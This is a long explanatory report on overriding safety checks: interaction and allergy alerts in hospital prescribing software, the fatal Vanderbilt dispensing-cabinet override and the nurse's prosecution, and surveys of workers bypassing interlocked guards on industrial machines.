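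Inappropriate overrides seem to be more dangerous than appropriate ones. Masud and colleagues cite research linking them to a sixfold increase in the risk of an adverse drug event, meaning an injury from a drug. In that research, two pharmacists judged 2,448 overrides from the Boston intensive care units and considered 81.6 percent appropriate. There were 16.5 possible or definite adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Nearly all of these events were only possibly due to the drug, and many were abnormal heart tracings. Still, the result suggests that pharmacists can tell which alerts matter, so better software might be able to identify them too.

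It's less clear that interaction alerts, as hospitals now use them, protect patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found only eight suitable studies, with 43,413 patients. Alerts had a modest effect on what doctors prescribed. The odds of the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent were 14% lower with alerts, but the confidence interval ran from 44% lower to 34% higher, so the alerts could be preventing a substantial share of these injuries or none.

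### A trial of a nearly hard stop

If doctors dismiss most warnings, a hospital could make an important warning harder to dismiss. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested this in a randomized trial at two Philadelphia hospitals. The alert warned against combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic sold as Bactrim. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. In an announcement from Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, Strom described this as one of the "very, very few" drug interactions that research has shown to matter.

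The researchers used what they called a nearly hard stop, which blocked the order unless the clinician took a deliberately inconvenient step to confirm that the patient needed both drugs. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician could either state in the order that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that affects people with weakened immune systems, or bypass the software by telephoning the pharmacist.

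Strom and colleagues randomly assigned half of 1,981 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to the new alert. For the other half, the control group, the hospitals kept their existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber to warn about the combination. The final analysis covered 1,971 clinicians, who placed 8,826 orders for the two drugs between August 2006 and February 2007.

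The desired response was that the clinician did not reorder the drug that had triggered the alert within ten minutes.

| | Nearly hard stop | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts analyzed | 194 | 148 |
| Desired response | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Reordered within ten minutes | 83 | 128 |
| of these, warfarin only | 78 | 121 |
| of these, the antibiotic only | 5 | 2 |
| of these, both drugs | 0 | 5 |
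| Treatment delays identified | 4 patients | none reported |

The nearly hard stop made clinicians much less likely to reorder the drug. Their adjusted odds of reordering were 0.12 times those in the control group (95 percent confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33). The ten-minute limit may have exaggerated the difference, because a pharmacist could easily take longer than that to notice an order and phone.

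However, four patients in the hard-stop group did not get a drug they needed on time. *The CPOE patient safety dogma is gradually coming apart at the seams* (2010), a post on a doctor's blog, gives the details from the full paper. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, which infectious disease specialists had recommended, and another never received it. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin. The trial presumably counted all four cases as desired responses, because the clinician had not reordered the drug within ten minutes.

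Penn Medicine reports that none of the four patients came to harm, but the university's ethics board ended the trial about a month early. The board had originally objected to the trial because it thought the new alert would so obviously work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical. It allowed the trial only if someone monitored patients for harm. Without that monitoring, the hospitals might have seen only the improvement from 13.5 to 57.2 percent and kept the alert.

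Clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of the 194 nearly hard stop alerts. If they had responded as they did to the pharmacist's call, the number would have been about 26. The nearly hard stop therefore prevented about 85 additional reorders and caused four delays, or roughly one delay for every 21 reorders prevented. Whether the benefit justifies the delays depends on how many of the 85 patients would have bled, and the trial did not measure patient outcomes.

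This was arguably a bad trade. Doctors can give the two drugs together if they frequently test how quickly the patient's blood clots, which is easy in a hospital. About 300 patients a year at the two hospitals received both. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that David Bates, who wrote an editorial on the trial, found the antibiotic delays especially worrying. The antibiotic is the best drug for some serious infections, and he considered going without it riskier than combining the two drugs.

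Strom thought clinicians had probably become distracted partway through the order and never phoned the pharmacy. A simpler way past the alert might have prevented some delays, but it would also have made the alert easier to dismiss. He recommended reserving hard stops for cases with no acceptable exception, such as prescribing a pregnant patient isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects. The warfarin combination did not meet this standard because some patients needed both drugs. ISMP's *Small Effort, Big Payoff… Automated Maximum Dose Alerts with Hard Stops* argues for hard stops on doses above a drug's maximum.

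### Removing, ranking and filtering alerts

Instead of making alerts stronger, prescribing software can show fewer weak ones. The best evidence for this approach comes from a randomized trial in nine Dutch intensive care units. Specialists and pharmacists first decided which drug interactions mattered in intensive care. They considered only 62 percent of the potential alerts relevant, according to NEJM Clinician. Each unit then switched at a randomly chosen time to software that displayed only high-risk interactions, so researchers could compare patients before and after the switch.

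Among 9,887 patients, doctors gave 26.2 high-risk drug combinations per 1,000 doses with the tailored alerts and 35.6 without them. After the researchers adjusted for differences between units and patients, the reduction was 12 percent (confidence interval 5 to 18 percent). Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) adds that patients had shorter stays in intensive care, and that monitoring improved when doctors could not avoid a risky combination.

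Only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before, so the trial partly compared selected alerts with no alerts. The 12 percent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of what a hospital would gain by deleting its least useful alerts. But it shows that a short list of alerts can change what doctors give patients. That is stronger evidence than an increase in the share of alerts doctors accept, which could rise just because the bad alerts are gone.

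A hospital that can't assemble its own experts might rely on the severity ratings supplied with the software, but these can be poor. In the German hospital, most of the alerts that the pharmacists found irrelevant carried the top rating. Some warned about the potassium in products that contain very little of it. Showing doctors the possible severity of an allergic reaction made almost no difference in Alabama, where they were overriding nearly every alert. Ranking is probably more useful for deciding which alerts to remove than for labeling those that remain.

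The primary care practices in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had screened out unimportant interaction alerts, and prescribers accepted 40 percent of those that remained. That is about twice the average acceptance rate implied by O'Sullivan and colleagues' review. But the practices may have differed from the settings in that review in other ways, and nearly a third of the sampled overrides were still inappropriate.

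Filtering takes more account of the individual patient. Masud and colleagues propose filtering alerts by the patient's drug history, since 70 percent of the allergy alerts in Alabama concerned a drug the patient had received before. In 52 percent of all the allergy alerts, the patient had received the drug after the allergy was recorded. They suggest that the hospital could safely suppress 52 to 70 percent of its allergy alerts.

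These percentages are better read as upper limits, because a patient who was given a drug did not necessarily tolerate it. The earlier dose may even have been a mistake, made when a clinician overrode an alert without considering it, and the filter would then suppress the next warning because of that mistake. Masud and colleagues acknowledge that such automatic overriding could explain part of the pattern, and that nobody yet knows how many alerts a hospital can suppress without making patients less safe.

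Other filters use laboratory results and details of the order. Researchers wrote such rules for eight high-priority interactions and tested them on past records from one hospital. The rules could have eliminated more than half of the interruptive alerts for those interactions. Machine learning could find patterns that nobody has written down as a rule, but the evidence for it is thinner. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a review, describes a prototype called HELIOT that combines notes about past reactions with data on drugs and their ingredients. In a test on artificial patient records, HELIOT identified relevant alerts more accurately than conventional rules. The Dutch trial measured what real patients received, so hospitals now have much better evidence for a list made by experts than for a machine-learning filter.

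### The risk of removing the wrong alert

All of these remedies risk removing an alert that would have saved a patient, as Ray and colleagues also warn. If doctors override a type of alert because they underestimate the danger, rather than because they are tired of alerts, removing some of those alerts could leave dangerous orders without a warning. In that case, a clearer message might work better.

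An alert protects a patient only if the doctor acts on it. Suppose the hospital in the invented example removes 603 alerts, of which 600 are false and 3 are real. Doctors now see 437 alerts, of which 42 are real. If they previously acted on half of the 45 real alerts, they prevented 22 or 23 dangerous orders. They would now need to act on 54 percent of the remaining 42 to prevent as many, and a higher rate would make patients safer overall.

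The argument fails if attention does not improve. The Dutch trial suggests that it can, but doctors elsewhere still overrode most interaction alerts after the number of alerts was greatly reduced. The argument also fails for alerts that doctors already heed. In the Boston intensive care units, doctors overrode only 2.3 percent of alerts about drugs unsuitable for elderly patients, so removing those alerts would have reduced protection and given doctors little relief.

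Switching off a drug alert is hard for a manager to defend afterward, even if it helps patients overall. If a patient dies from an interaction the alert would have flagged, investigators can identify the decision and whoever made it, but they will probably blame the doctor if the alert was left on and the doctor missed it among hundreds of false ones.

Pharmacists can also check prescriptions. At the German hospital, pharmacists who joined the ward rounds made 244 recommendations to improve patients' treatment, 158 of them unrelated to any alert. Doctors accepted 92 percent of all the recommendations. A hospital could ask its pharmacists to watch for the interactions it no longer warns doctors about. Before permanently removing an alert, it could also hide the alert from doctors for a few months while the software records when it would have appeared, then have someone check what happened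 to those patients.

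## The fatal medication cabinet override at Vanderbilt

In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, used the override on a drug cabinet to get a sedative. She took out a paralyzing drug by mistake and gave it to a patient, Charlene Murphey, who died the next day. Prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide, although they did not allege that she meant any harm.

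Most of the details come from Vaught's trial and from federal inspectors, who visited the hospital ten months after the death because of an anonymous tip.

### How a cabinet and its override work

Automated dispensing cabinets are computer-controlled sets of drawers that hold a ward's drugs. Almost all American hospitals have them. Grissinger (2015), in *Medication Errors Involving Overrides of Healthcare Technology*, explains that hospitals can link the cabinets to the pharmacy's computers so that a pharmacist checks each order for problems such as allergies and unsafe doses. After the pharmacist approves it, the drug appears in the patient's profile on the cabinet's screen, and the nurse can take it out.

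Some patients need a drug before a pharmacist can review the order, so the cabinet also has an override. It lets the nurse search a longer list of drugs chosen by the hospital and remove one without the review. Grissinger points out that "override" has a different meaning in prescribing software, where it means dismissing an alert about a particular danger.

The override skips the pharmacist's check and also lets a nurse pick a drug that nobody ordered for the patient. At Vanderbilt, a pharmacist had already approved the right drug, but the override let Vaught choose a different one.

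### The afternoon of December 26

Murphey, who was 75, had entered the hospital two days earlier with bleeding in her brain. She was improving and waiting for a bed on an ordinary ward when she went to radiology for a PET scan. She told a technician that she was claustrophobic, and her doctor ordered Versed, a brand name for the sedative midazolam. According to the inspectors' timeline, the order reached the cabinet at 2:47 p.m., and a pharmacist approved it at 2:49.

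The radiology nurses declined to give the drug because they thought Murphey would need monitoring afterward. The technician recalled that Murphey's nurse disagreed about the monitoring and offered to send someone. Murphey's nurse was covering for a colleague at lunch, so she asked Vaught, who was helping wherever the unit needed her that day. Vaught was also training a new nurse, and the two were on their way to the emergency department to test a patient's swallowing.

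ISMP's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* reconstructs what happened at the cabinet from the inspection report. Vaught typed "VE" into the search field in Murphey's profile and found nothing, because the drug was listed as midazolam and the cabinet searched for generic names unless the user changed a setting. At 2:59, ten minutes after the pharmacist had approved the sedative, she switched to the override, typed "VE" again and selected the first result, vecuronium. Vaught told the inspectors she had been talking to the trainee while she searched.

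Vecuronium paralyzes the muscles, including those that control breathing, but leaves the patient conscious. Doctors use it when a ventilator or another person is breathing for the patient. Vaught injected what she thought was 1 mg of Versed and left for the emergency department. Nearly half an hour later, a hospital transporter found Murphey unresponsive. Staff restarted her heart, but lack of oxygen had damaged her brain, and she died at 1:07 a.m. after doctors withdrew life support.

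Another nurse noticed the name on the vial that afternoon and asked Vaught about it. Vaught immediately told Murphey's doctors that she had given the wrong drug.

### Checks that failed or did not exist

After Vaught chose the override, several other checks could have stopped the error or limited the harm.

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pharmacist's review | The override skipped it, so no pharmacist reviewed the vecuronium. |
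| Warning about overrides | A red box on the screen said that overrides were for urgent orders. Vaught continued. |
| Warnings about paralysis at the cabinet | A hospital pharmacist testified that there was a pop-up message and a label on the drug's pocket. Vaught did not act on them. |
| Form of the drug | Versed is a liquid and vecuronium is a powder. Vaught noticed the powder but assumed it was a substitute product. |
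| Name on the vial | Vaught read the mixing directions on the back but not the name on the front. |
| Warning on the vial's cap | The cap said that the drug was a paralyzing agent. Vaught missed or misunderstood this. |
| Barcode scan at the bedside | Radiology had no barcode scanning. |
| Monitoring by a nurse | Vaught left after the injection. The hospital's drug policy did not say how to monitor patients. |
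| Camera in the waiting room | Technicians could see Murphey, but the picture was too blurry to show whether she was breathing. |

The hospital was introducing barcode scanning one area at a time and had not yet reached radiology, which was next. A scan would have shown that Murphey had no order for vecuronium, although Vaught might have overridden that warning too. Monitoring might have saved Murphey even after the injection, because a nurse who saw her stop breathing could have called for help much sooner.

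Two of the cabinet's warnings probably meant little to Vaught. The hospital's patient safety manager told inspectors about an alert that the drug was not in Murphey's profile. Vaught had just searched the profile for Versed and not found it, so this alert would have matched what she already believed. The red box appeared because she was using the override, so it didn't indicate that she had picked the wrong drug.

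The warnings about paralysis are harder to explain away. Michigan Public's *As a nurse faces prison for a deadly error, her colleagues worry* (2022) reports that prosecutors counted at least five warnings or pop-ups telling Vaught she was taking out a paralyzing drug. It's unclear how noticeable these were. ISMP says the hospital had no specific precautions for taking paralyzing drugs by override. NewsChannel 5's *Trial for RaDonda Vaught, former Vanderbilt nurse, continues into second day* quotes the director of the hospital's medication safety program, the pharmacist who described the pop-up and the label. The warning on the cap is undisputed because the inspectors saw the vial.

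### How routine were overrides?

Vaught told the state nursing board in 2021 that the hospital had instructed nurses to use overrides because a new electronic record system was causing delays at the cabinets. She said nurses used overrides every day and couldn't "get a bag of fluids for a patient without using an override function." By her account, Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 overrides in three days.

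According to Becker's Hospital Review, her lawyer, Peter Strianse, said that the record system, the cabinets and the pharmacy were not communicating promptly, and that the hospital's short-term solution was to have staff override the cabinets' safeguards.

Ethan Gulley, a former Vanderbilt nurse who testified for the prosecution, supported part of this account. He said that all the hospital's nurses were having delays at the cabinets in late 2017 and could use overrides to get around them, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*. But the hospital's medication safety officer testified that the technical problems had ended weeks before Murphey's death, according to a case summary from the University of Florida (2022).

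Prosecutors called the override reckless and made it central to the homicide charge. The hospital has neither confirmed nor denied that its nurses widely used overrides to avoid delays. Its written policy required a pharmacist to review orders for high-risk drugs, including vecuronium, unless waiting would harm the patient. A sedative for a scan would not normally fall under that exception. The scan couldn't start until an hour after the technician injected the tracer, so there was probably time to call the pharmacy, although Vaught may not have known this.

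Vaught couldn't find the sedative because she searched for a brand name. It had been in Murphey's profile for ten minutes, so a cabinet delay did not cause this override. But if drugs were often missing from the cabinets, a nurse who found nothing under "VE" would have had little reason to suspect her search. Overriding would have been the normal next step, and if her managers had told her to do it, she would have been following local practice. That would differ from the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept breaking the rules.

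### The verdict and the sentence

On March 25, 2022, after a three-day trial, a jury convicted Vaught of gross neglect of an impaired adult and criminally negligent homicide, a lesser offense than the reckless homicide prosecutors had charged. Under the sentencing guidelines, the neglect conviction carried three to six years in prison and the homicide conviction one to two, according to Michigan Public.

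WHYY's *Tennessee nurse convicted in lethal drug error sentenced to 3 years probation* reports that in May the judge gave Vaught three years of probation and no prison time, and agreed to expunge the conviction if she completed the probation. The Hospitalist quotes some of the judge's reasons, including that Vaught had no criminal record and would never practice nursing again. The nursing board had already revoked her license.

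The hospital received no punishment. It fired Vaught about a week after the death and reached a settlement that barred Murphey's family from discussing the case publicly. Federal inspectors found that the hospital had failed to report the error to regulators as the law required. The original death certificate gave a natural cause of death and did not mention vecuronium. The medical examiner later attributed the death to vecuronium poisoning, according to Fort Worth Report's *Should medical errors be criminalized* (2022).

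A state investigator testified that Tennessee's health department thought the hospital carried a "heavy burden of responsibility." According to her notes, a department lawyer said the department could discipline a malpractice error only if it involved gross negligence.

Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) records that inspectors found patients in "immediate jeopardy," which put the hospital's Medicare payments at risk. The hospital's correction plan set new rules for monitoring patients during transport and after they receive drugs, and required staff to complete training before their next shift. The hospital said the plan was not an admission of fault. The government accepted the plan on November 29, 2018, according to Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* (2018).

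### Individual blame and system failure

The case for blaming Vaught is that she could have avoided the error without special technology. She had the vial in her hand and read its directions, so she could have read its name. Prosecutors argued that she ignored her training, and that the lack of scanners in radiology made it more important to check the five rights herself. The hospital made a similar argument to the federal inspectors. Its risk director pointed to the five rights and basic nursing care, and another official said Vaught had gone past numerous safety points.

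ISMP's *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022) argues that the hospital had made the mistake easy. The cabinet offered a paralyzing drug after a user typed two letters, didn't search brand and generic names together, and stored the vials loose instead of in a sealed emergency kit. Doctors could still order "Versed," a brand off the market since 2003. ISMP had published advice on safer storage of paralyzing drugs in 2016, a year before Murphey died.

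Errors at other hospitals are good evidence for ISMP's view. Before and after Murphey's death, ISMP received reports of nurses who typed "VE" for Versed and took out vecuronium. If Vaught's carelessness were the whole explanation, different nurses would be unlikely to make the same mistake with the same two letters. Vaught could still have been careless, since most nurses who used overrides presumably read the label.

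The legal dispute was mostly about whether Vaught had been reckless, meaning that she consciously ignored a substantial and unjustifiable risk. ISMP says the prosecution proved that she ignored procedures but not that she recognized the danger. The jury may have agreed, since it rejected the reckless homicide charge. Criminal negligence is a lower standard that covers people who should have seen a serious risk but did not, so ISMP's argument is weaker against the actual verdict.

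ISMP also objects that nobody would have prosecuted Vaught if Murphey had survived. This is true of any homicide charge, and many people accept that the law should treat a death more seriously than a near miss. The objection is stronger when applied to how hospitals learn from errors. A hospital that reacts only after a death will ignore the same mistake when the patient survives because they were already on a ventilator.

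Both Vaught's inattention and the cabinet's design contributed to the death, but firing her did not change what the cabinet would offer the next nurse who typed "VE." The hospital seems to have recognized this. In early 2018 it removed vecuronium from the override list, but it left rocuronium, another paralyzing drug. When inspectors asked for a demonstration that November, a pharmacist typed "RO," and the rocuronium drawer opened. Hospital officials said that staff needed the drug immediately in emergencies and that delays were the greater risk.

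### Did the prosecution discourage error reports?

Vaught reported her error on the day she made it, and prosecutors later used her statements against her. A nurse who knows this has a reason to stay silent about an error nobody else has noticed. ISMP and the American Nurses Association warned that the conviction would discourage reporting, as did nurses interviewed by Fortune (2022).

*This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with eight nurses at an academic hospital between May and July 2022. The nurses said the case made them and their colleagues more afraid to report errors. Some described delaying treatment until a doctor had put a spoken order in writing, and one said she would be more cautious about overrides. The interviews show the fear was real, but eight volunteers at one hospital can't show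 whether nurses reported fewer errors.

The few figures available suggest the opposite. Becker's Hospital Review's *What's changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught's conviction* describes a rise in error reports at two large health systems, Hackensack Meridian Health and Cleveland Clinic. But Hackensack had made its reporting software easier to use, had begun rewarding staff for reporting near misses, and had fewer COVID-19 patients. Cleveland Clinic attributed its increase to its safety program. Reports might have risen even more without the conviction, and health systems where reporting fell may have been less willing to talk to a trade publication.

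A rise in reports could also mean that staff made more errors. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to count errors independently, for example by direct observation, at the same hospitals before and after the case. The counting would have to start before Vaught's arrest in 2019, because the fear of prosecution began before the verdict.

Kentucky may provide a better test. In March 2024, the state gave health workers immunity from criminal prosecution for unintentional errors, with exceptions for conduct such as willful or malicious harm. Researchers could compare error reporting there and in neighboring states, though the law may have little effect if nurses mainly fear losing their jobs or licenses.

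### What 583 override reports can show

Errors after cabinet overrides were known well before Murphey's death. Grissinger searched Pennsylvania's database of medication errors for reports from 2013 and 2014 that mentioned overrides. He excluded cases such as justified emergency overrides, which left 583 reports. Of these, 449 (77 percent) involved dispensing cabinets, 48 involved prescribing software, and 44 involved barcode scanning.

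The most common cabinet error was taking a drug that nobody had ordered for the patient. In one case, a nurse misread a comment about warfarin in the medication record as an order for 2 mg and used an override to get it. The pharmacy found the mistake the next day when it reviewed the overrides. The next most common error was taking the wrong drug. One nurse took Humalog, a fast-acting insulin, for a patient who was supposed to get Humulin R.

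More than three-quarters of the 583 errors reached a patient, but only two caused harm. Murphey's death was therefore an extreme outcome of a common kind of error. Low rates of harm can make overrides seem safer than they are, because a few drugs, such as vecuronium, are far more dangerous than most.

Intensive care units and emergency departments accounted for less than a quarter of the care areas in the reports, even though their patients are the most likely to need drugs urgently. Grissinger had excluded reports in which the override was clinically justified, which probably removed more cases from these units than from other wards. The low share may also mean that nurses on ordinary wards often used overrides for convenience.

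The 77 percent figure does not mean that cabinet overrides are more dangerous than other overrides. Nurses may use them more often, or pharmacies may notice the resulting errors more easily. An error rate requires the number of overrides and the number of resulting errors, and the reports give neither. The 449 reports would amount to one for every 223 overrides if Pennsylvania's nurses had used cabinet overrides 100,000 times in those two years, or one for every 2,227 if they had used them a million times.

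Even these rates would count only reported errors. Staff may not notice an error, may be afraid to report it, or may write a report without mentioning the override. A hospital can also keep a fatal error from its regulators, as Vanderbilt did.

Cabinet logs are a better starting point because they also record the overrides that went well. Grissinger cites a study by Kester and colleagues that reviewed 470 overrides and found that 11.7 percent, or about 55, differed from the written orders. Most of these differences had not been properly documented. The study measured how often overrides differed from orders at one hospital, but not how often they caused harm.

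### Longer searches and shorter override lists

After the case became public, ISMP urged cabinet manufacturers to require at least five letters in a drug search. *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away* (Kelman, 2022) describes how the two largest manufacturers responded. Omnicell added a five-letter search in 2020 but left it off unless a hospital turned it on. BD, which makes Pyxis cabinets, raised its default minimum to three letters in 2019. It made five letters standard in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review, although BD had said hospitals would be able to turn this off.

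Typing three letters would have kept vecuronium out of Vaught's results, but "VER" also matches verapamil, a heart drug. Two years after Murphey's death, another nurse mixed up verapamil and Versed after searching by override with only the first few letters. A search for "VERSE" would match neither vecuronium nor verapamil, but if the cabinet still searched only generic names, it would also miss midazolam, the generic name for Versed, and the nurse would have to find another way to get the sedative. ISMP therefore also wants cabinets to search brand and generic names together.

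ISMP expects a five-letter minimum to prevent nearly all errors of this kind, because few cabinets hold two drugs that share their first five letters. This prediction is based on drug names, and no published study appears to compare error rates before and after hospitals adopted the longer search. Kelman found seven mix-ups or near misses since Vaught's arrest in which staff had typed three or fewer letters, but these cases don't show how many errors the longer search prevents.

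It's also unclear how many hospitals use it now. By 2023, adopters included Hackensack Meridian Health and Ballad Health, a chain of 21 hospitals in Tennessee and Virginia. BD's change probably added many more, but older cabinets may not be able to run the new software. A national survey of cabinet settings would give a more reliable count than manufacturers' announcements.

Requiring more letters in the search would not prevent the most common error in the Pennsylvania reports. The nurse who misread the warfarin comment was looking for warfarin and would have found it however many letters she had to type. A shorter override list could have stopped her by leaving out warfarin, which patients rarely need so urgently that a pharmacist can't check the order first.

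Lorie Brown, a former president of the American Association of Nurse Attorneys, told Kaiser Health News that nurses should never be able to get the paralyzing drug vecuronium by override. But doctors sometimes need a paralyzing drug immediately to put a breathing tube into a patient. ISMP accepts this and suggests keeping the drugs in sealed kits for that purpose. Cabinets can also prompt the nurse to confirm that the patient is on a ventilator, or require a second person to check the drug. According to ISMP, many hospitals had started using such kits and had added barcode scanning in radiology by 2022, but it gives no figures.

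The longer search has caused delays at some hospitals. At Ballad Health, so many nurses misspelled tranexamic acid, which helps blood clot, that managers posted reminders of the correct spelling. A nurse near Atlanta told Kelman that she spent almost 20 minutes looking for Solu-Medrol, an anti-inflammatory drug, because she had left out the hyphen. She eventually gave up and took the drug from an old cart the hospital kept for power outages. If the search had ignored hyphens, she would not have needed the cart, and Versed would have been no easier to confuse with vecuronium.

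## Bypassed guards on industrial machines

The cabinet at Vanderbilt had an official override, but an interlocked guard on an industrial machine normally has none. The guard is a door or cover connected to the machine's controls. The machine stops when a worker opens the guard and can't restart until the guard is closed. Some guards also stay locked until the moving parts have stopped. If a worker bypasses the interlock, the machine can run with the guard open, and anyone nearby can reach into the moving parts.

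Workers have little need to open the guard while the machine runs during ordinary production, but setup, clearing jams and cleaning are harder with it closed. A worker setting up the machine may need to watch the tool approach the metal to adjust it. Clearing a jam may require seeing where the material catches, which is impossible if the machine stops as soon as the guard opens. A roller may be easier to clean while it turns.

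Manufacturers can provide a safer mode for such work. *Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, a text from the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), describes modes in which dangerous parts move only while the operator holds down a button. If a machine has no such mode, or the mode is too slow for the job, the worker may have to either bypass the guard or leave the job undone.

### The German survey of 2006

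By 2003, inspectors from German accident insurers were reporting serious accidents on machines with bypassed guards, but the insurers' statistics did not record bypassing as a cause. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues therefore conducted two surveys, mainly about metalworking (*Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, 2006).

In the first survey, 940 people estimated how often workers defeated protective devices, such as guards, light barriers and two-hand controls. About 65 percent were inspectors or company safety specialists, and the rest were other company staff and managers attending training courses. On average, respondents estimated that 14.1 percent of devices were permanently defeated and 22.7 percent temporarily, or almost 37 percent in total.

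That total is an average of widely varying opinions. Company safety specialists put it at 32 percent. Later publications sometimes treat the estimate as a measurement. KAN's *Machine safety* (2012), for example, says the study had "shown" that around 37 percent of devices were defeated.

The respondents also gave 1,605 explanations for why workers did this. According to the questionnaire results DGUV published, 43 percent concerned time, such as working faster or being under pressure to produce more. Another 15 percent concerned convenience. Poorly designed machines or guards accounted for 11 percent, as did workers not knowing about the danger or underestimating it.

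The second survey examined 202 machines on which inspectors had found a defeated device or company staff had pointed one out. It had no comparison group of machines with working guards, so it can't show what makes a machine more likely to have a defeated device. But it describes the circumstances in more detail.

A likely explanation for the bypassing is that many machines had no safe way to do necessary work. Old machinery was not the main problem, since 58 percent of the machines with a known age dated from 1995 or later. Apfeld and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the share of machines with no safe alternative. Among machines whose guards workers had defeated for automatic production, it is 30 to 40 percent in one chapter and 60 percent in another. Even at the lower figure, stricter enforcement alone would have left many workers unable to do part of their job.

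Defeating a guard could also save time. In 68 of the questionnaires, respondents estimated how much longer it took to clear a fault with the guard working. The average was 59 percent longer, but some answers as high as 600 percent raised the average, so the typical saving was probably smaller.

In 69 percent of cases, workers who bypassed a guard for a task did not restore it afterward for automatic production, although they could nearly always have done so quickly. If workers bypass a guard to clear a ten-minute jam, everyone who uses the machine may therefore be unprotected for months.

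Operators rated bypassing guards as much less dangerous than inspectors and safety specialists did, with an average of 2.5 compared with 4.2 on a scale from 1 (very low danger) to 6 (very high). However, inspectors often filled in the operators' part of the questionnaire themselves, so some of the operator ratings are inspectors' guesses. The ratings were similar whether or not company staff had taken part, which suggests that the gap is real.

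Operators had a poor basis for judging the risk, though the inspectors' higher rating may also be wrong. Most operators had worked on the machine without an accident, just as most nurses who scan a copied wristband have never harmed a patient. Accidents had occurred on 27 of the 202 machines and near accidents on 13, though the bypassed guard had not necessarily caused them.

### What managers knew

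Respondents said that the company tolerated the defeated guard in almost 60 percent of the 202 cases and expected operators to work this way in 14 percent. In the larger survey, an estimated 34 percent of companies tolerated the practice. The difference is unsurprising because the 202 cases came only from companies where someone had already defeated a guard.

In 19 cases, the manufacturer's own service staff had shown the company how to defeat the safety device. Workers in these factories could reasonably have concluded that the rule against doing so was not meant seriously.

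Defeating a guard also hid the machine's faults from people who could have corrected them. DGUV points out in its full report on the survey that as long as operators can clear faults this way, the company's buyer doesn't hear about them and has no reason to complain to the manufacturer. In 30 percent of cases, respondents said that operators sometimes concealed a fault and fixed it themselves. Tucker and Edmondson observed the same first-order problem solving among nurses.

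### Newer figures

The 2006 results describe machines that are now more than twenty years old. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) reports a survey from 2020 to 2022 that covered more industries.

| | Survey published in 2006 | Survey from 2020 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 940 | 839 |
| What they estimated | Share of protective devices | Share of machines |
| Permanently defeated | 14.1% | 10.0% |
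| Temporarily defeated | 22.7% | 17.2% |
| Total | 36.8% | 27.2% |
| Industries | Mainly metalworking | All; 39.6% in wood and metal |

The older survey counted devices and the newer one counted machines, so the totals do not show that the problem shrank by a quarter. If a worker defeats one of a machine's three guards, that is a third of its guards in the older count but a whole machine in the newer one. The 39.6 percent for wood and metalworking is therefore compatible with a decline since 2006, no change or an increase.

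In the newer survey, 57 percent of respondents thought workers defeated guards on fewer machines than ten years earlier, and 19 percent thought the opposite. The insurers recruited respondents through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, so people particularly interested in the problem may have been more likely to answer.

The tasks that tempted people to bypass guards were much the same as before. Respondents most often named finding and clearing faults (63 percent), setting up and adjusting machines (52 percent) and repairs (51 percent). In the older survey, where respondents chose three tasks from a list, clearing faults and setting up machines were also the top choices, and 21 percent chose cleaning and maintenance.

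Of the respondents, 50.7 percent knew of a case in which a superior was aware of a defeated guard. At companies that tolerated the practice, an estimated 33 percent of machines had a defeated guard, compared with 22.9 percent at other companies. Among respondents from the tolerant companies, 36.8 percent reported an accident caused by a defeated guard, compared with 17.9 percent of other respondents.

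DGUV takes this as a sign of managers' "huge influence." Managers probably have some influence, but they may also tolerate defeated guards because their machines are hard to use with the guards working. Small companies tolerated defeated guards more often and were less likely to consider the problem when buying machines, so unsuitable machines could explain part of the difference.

EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) attributes about 10,000 injuries a year to defeated devices and links the figure to this survey. The questionnaire asked only whether an accident had ever happened, not how many had happened, so the figure must be based on other data or assumptions.

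### Scoring the incentive to defeat a guard

The insurers' research institute developed a method for finding guards that workers are likely to defeat, ideally before anyone does. In the web version, DGUV's *MaSeM*, the assessor enters the machine's operating modes, its protective devices, and every task that workers carry out in the area each device protects. For each task, the assessor then enters what a worker would gain by defeating the device, such as higher output or a better view, and ranks the benefits.

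The ranking matters less than two questions that, according to DGUV's *A new app* (2018), the assessor must ask: does the chosen operating mode permit the task, and can a worker do it without defeating the device? If either answer is no, the machine is not safe, however small the other benefits of defeating the device are. If both answers are yes, even a minor benefit is an incentive that someone should reduce.

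A computer-controlled lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. According to the 2006 report, operators sometimes polish the spinning part with an abrasive, but set-up mode on some lathes was too slow for this, so they did it in automatic mode with the guard bypassed. The guard can also slow production, because the operator has to wait for the spindle to stop and the door to unlock before changing a part. At a hypothetical ten seconds per change and 200 changes per shift, the waiting adds up to about 33 minutes.

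| Question | Polishing a part during set-up | Changing parts during production |
|---|---|---|
| Does the operating mode permit the task? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the operator do it with the guard working? | No, the spindle is too slow | Yes |
| What would the operator gain by defeating the guard? | The ability to do the task | Up to 33 minutes per shift |
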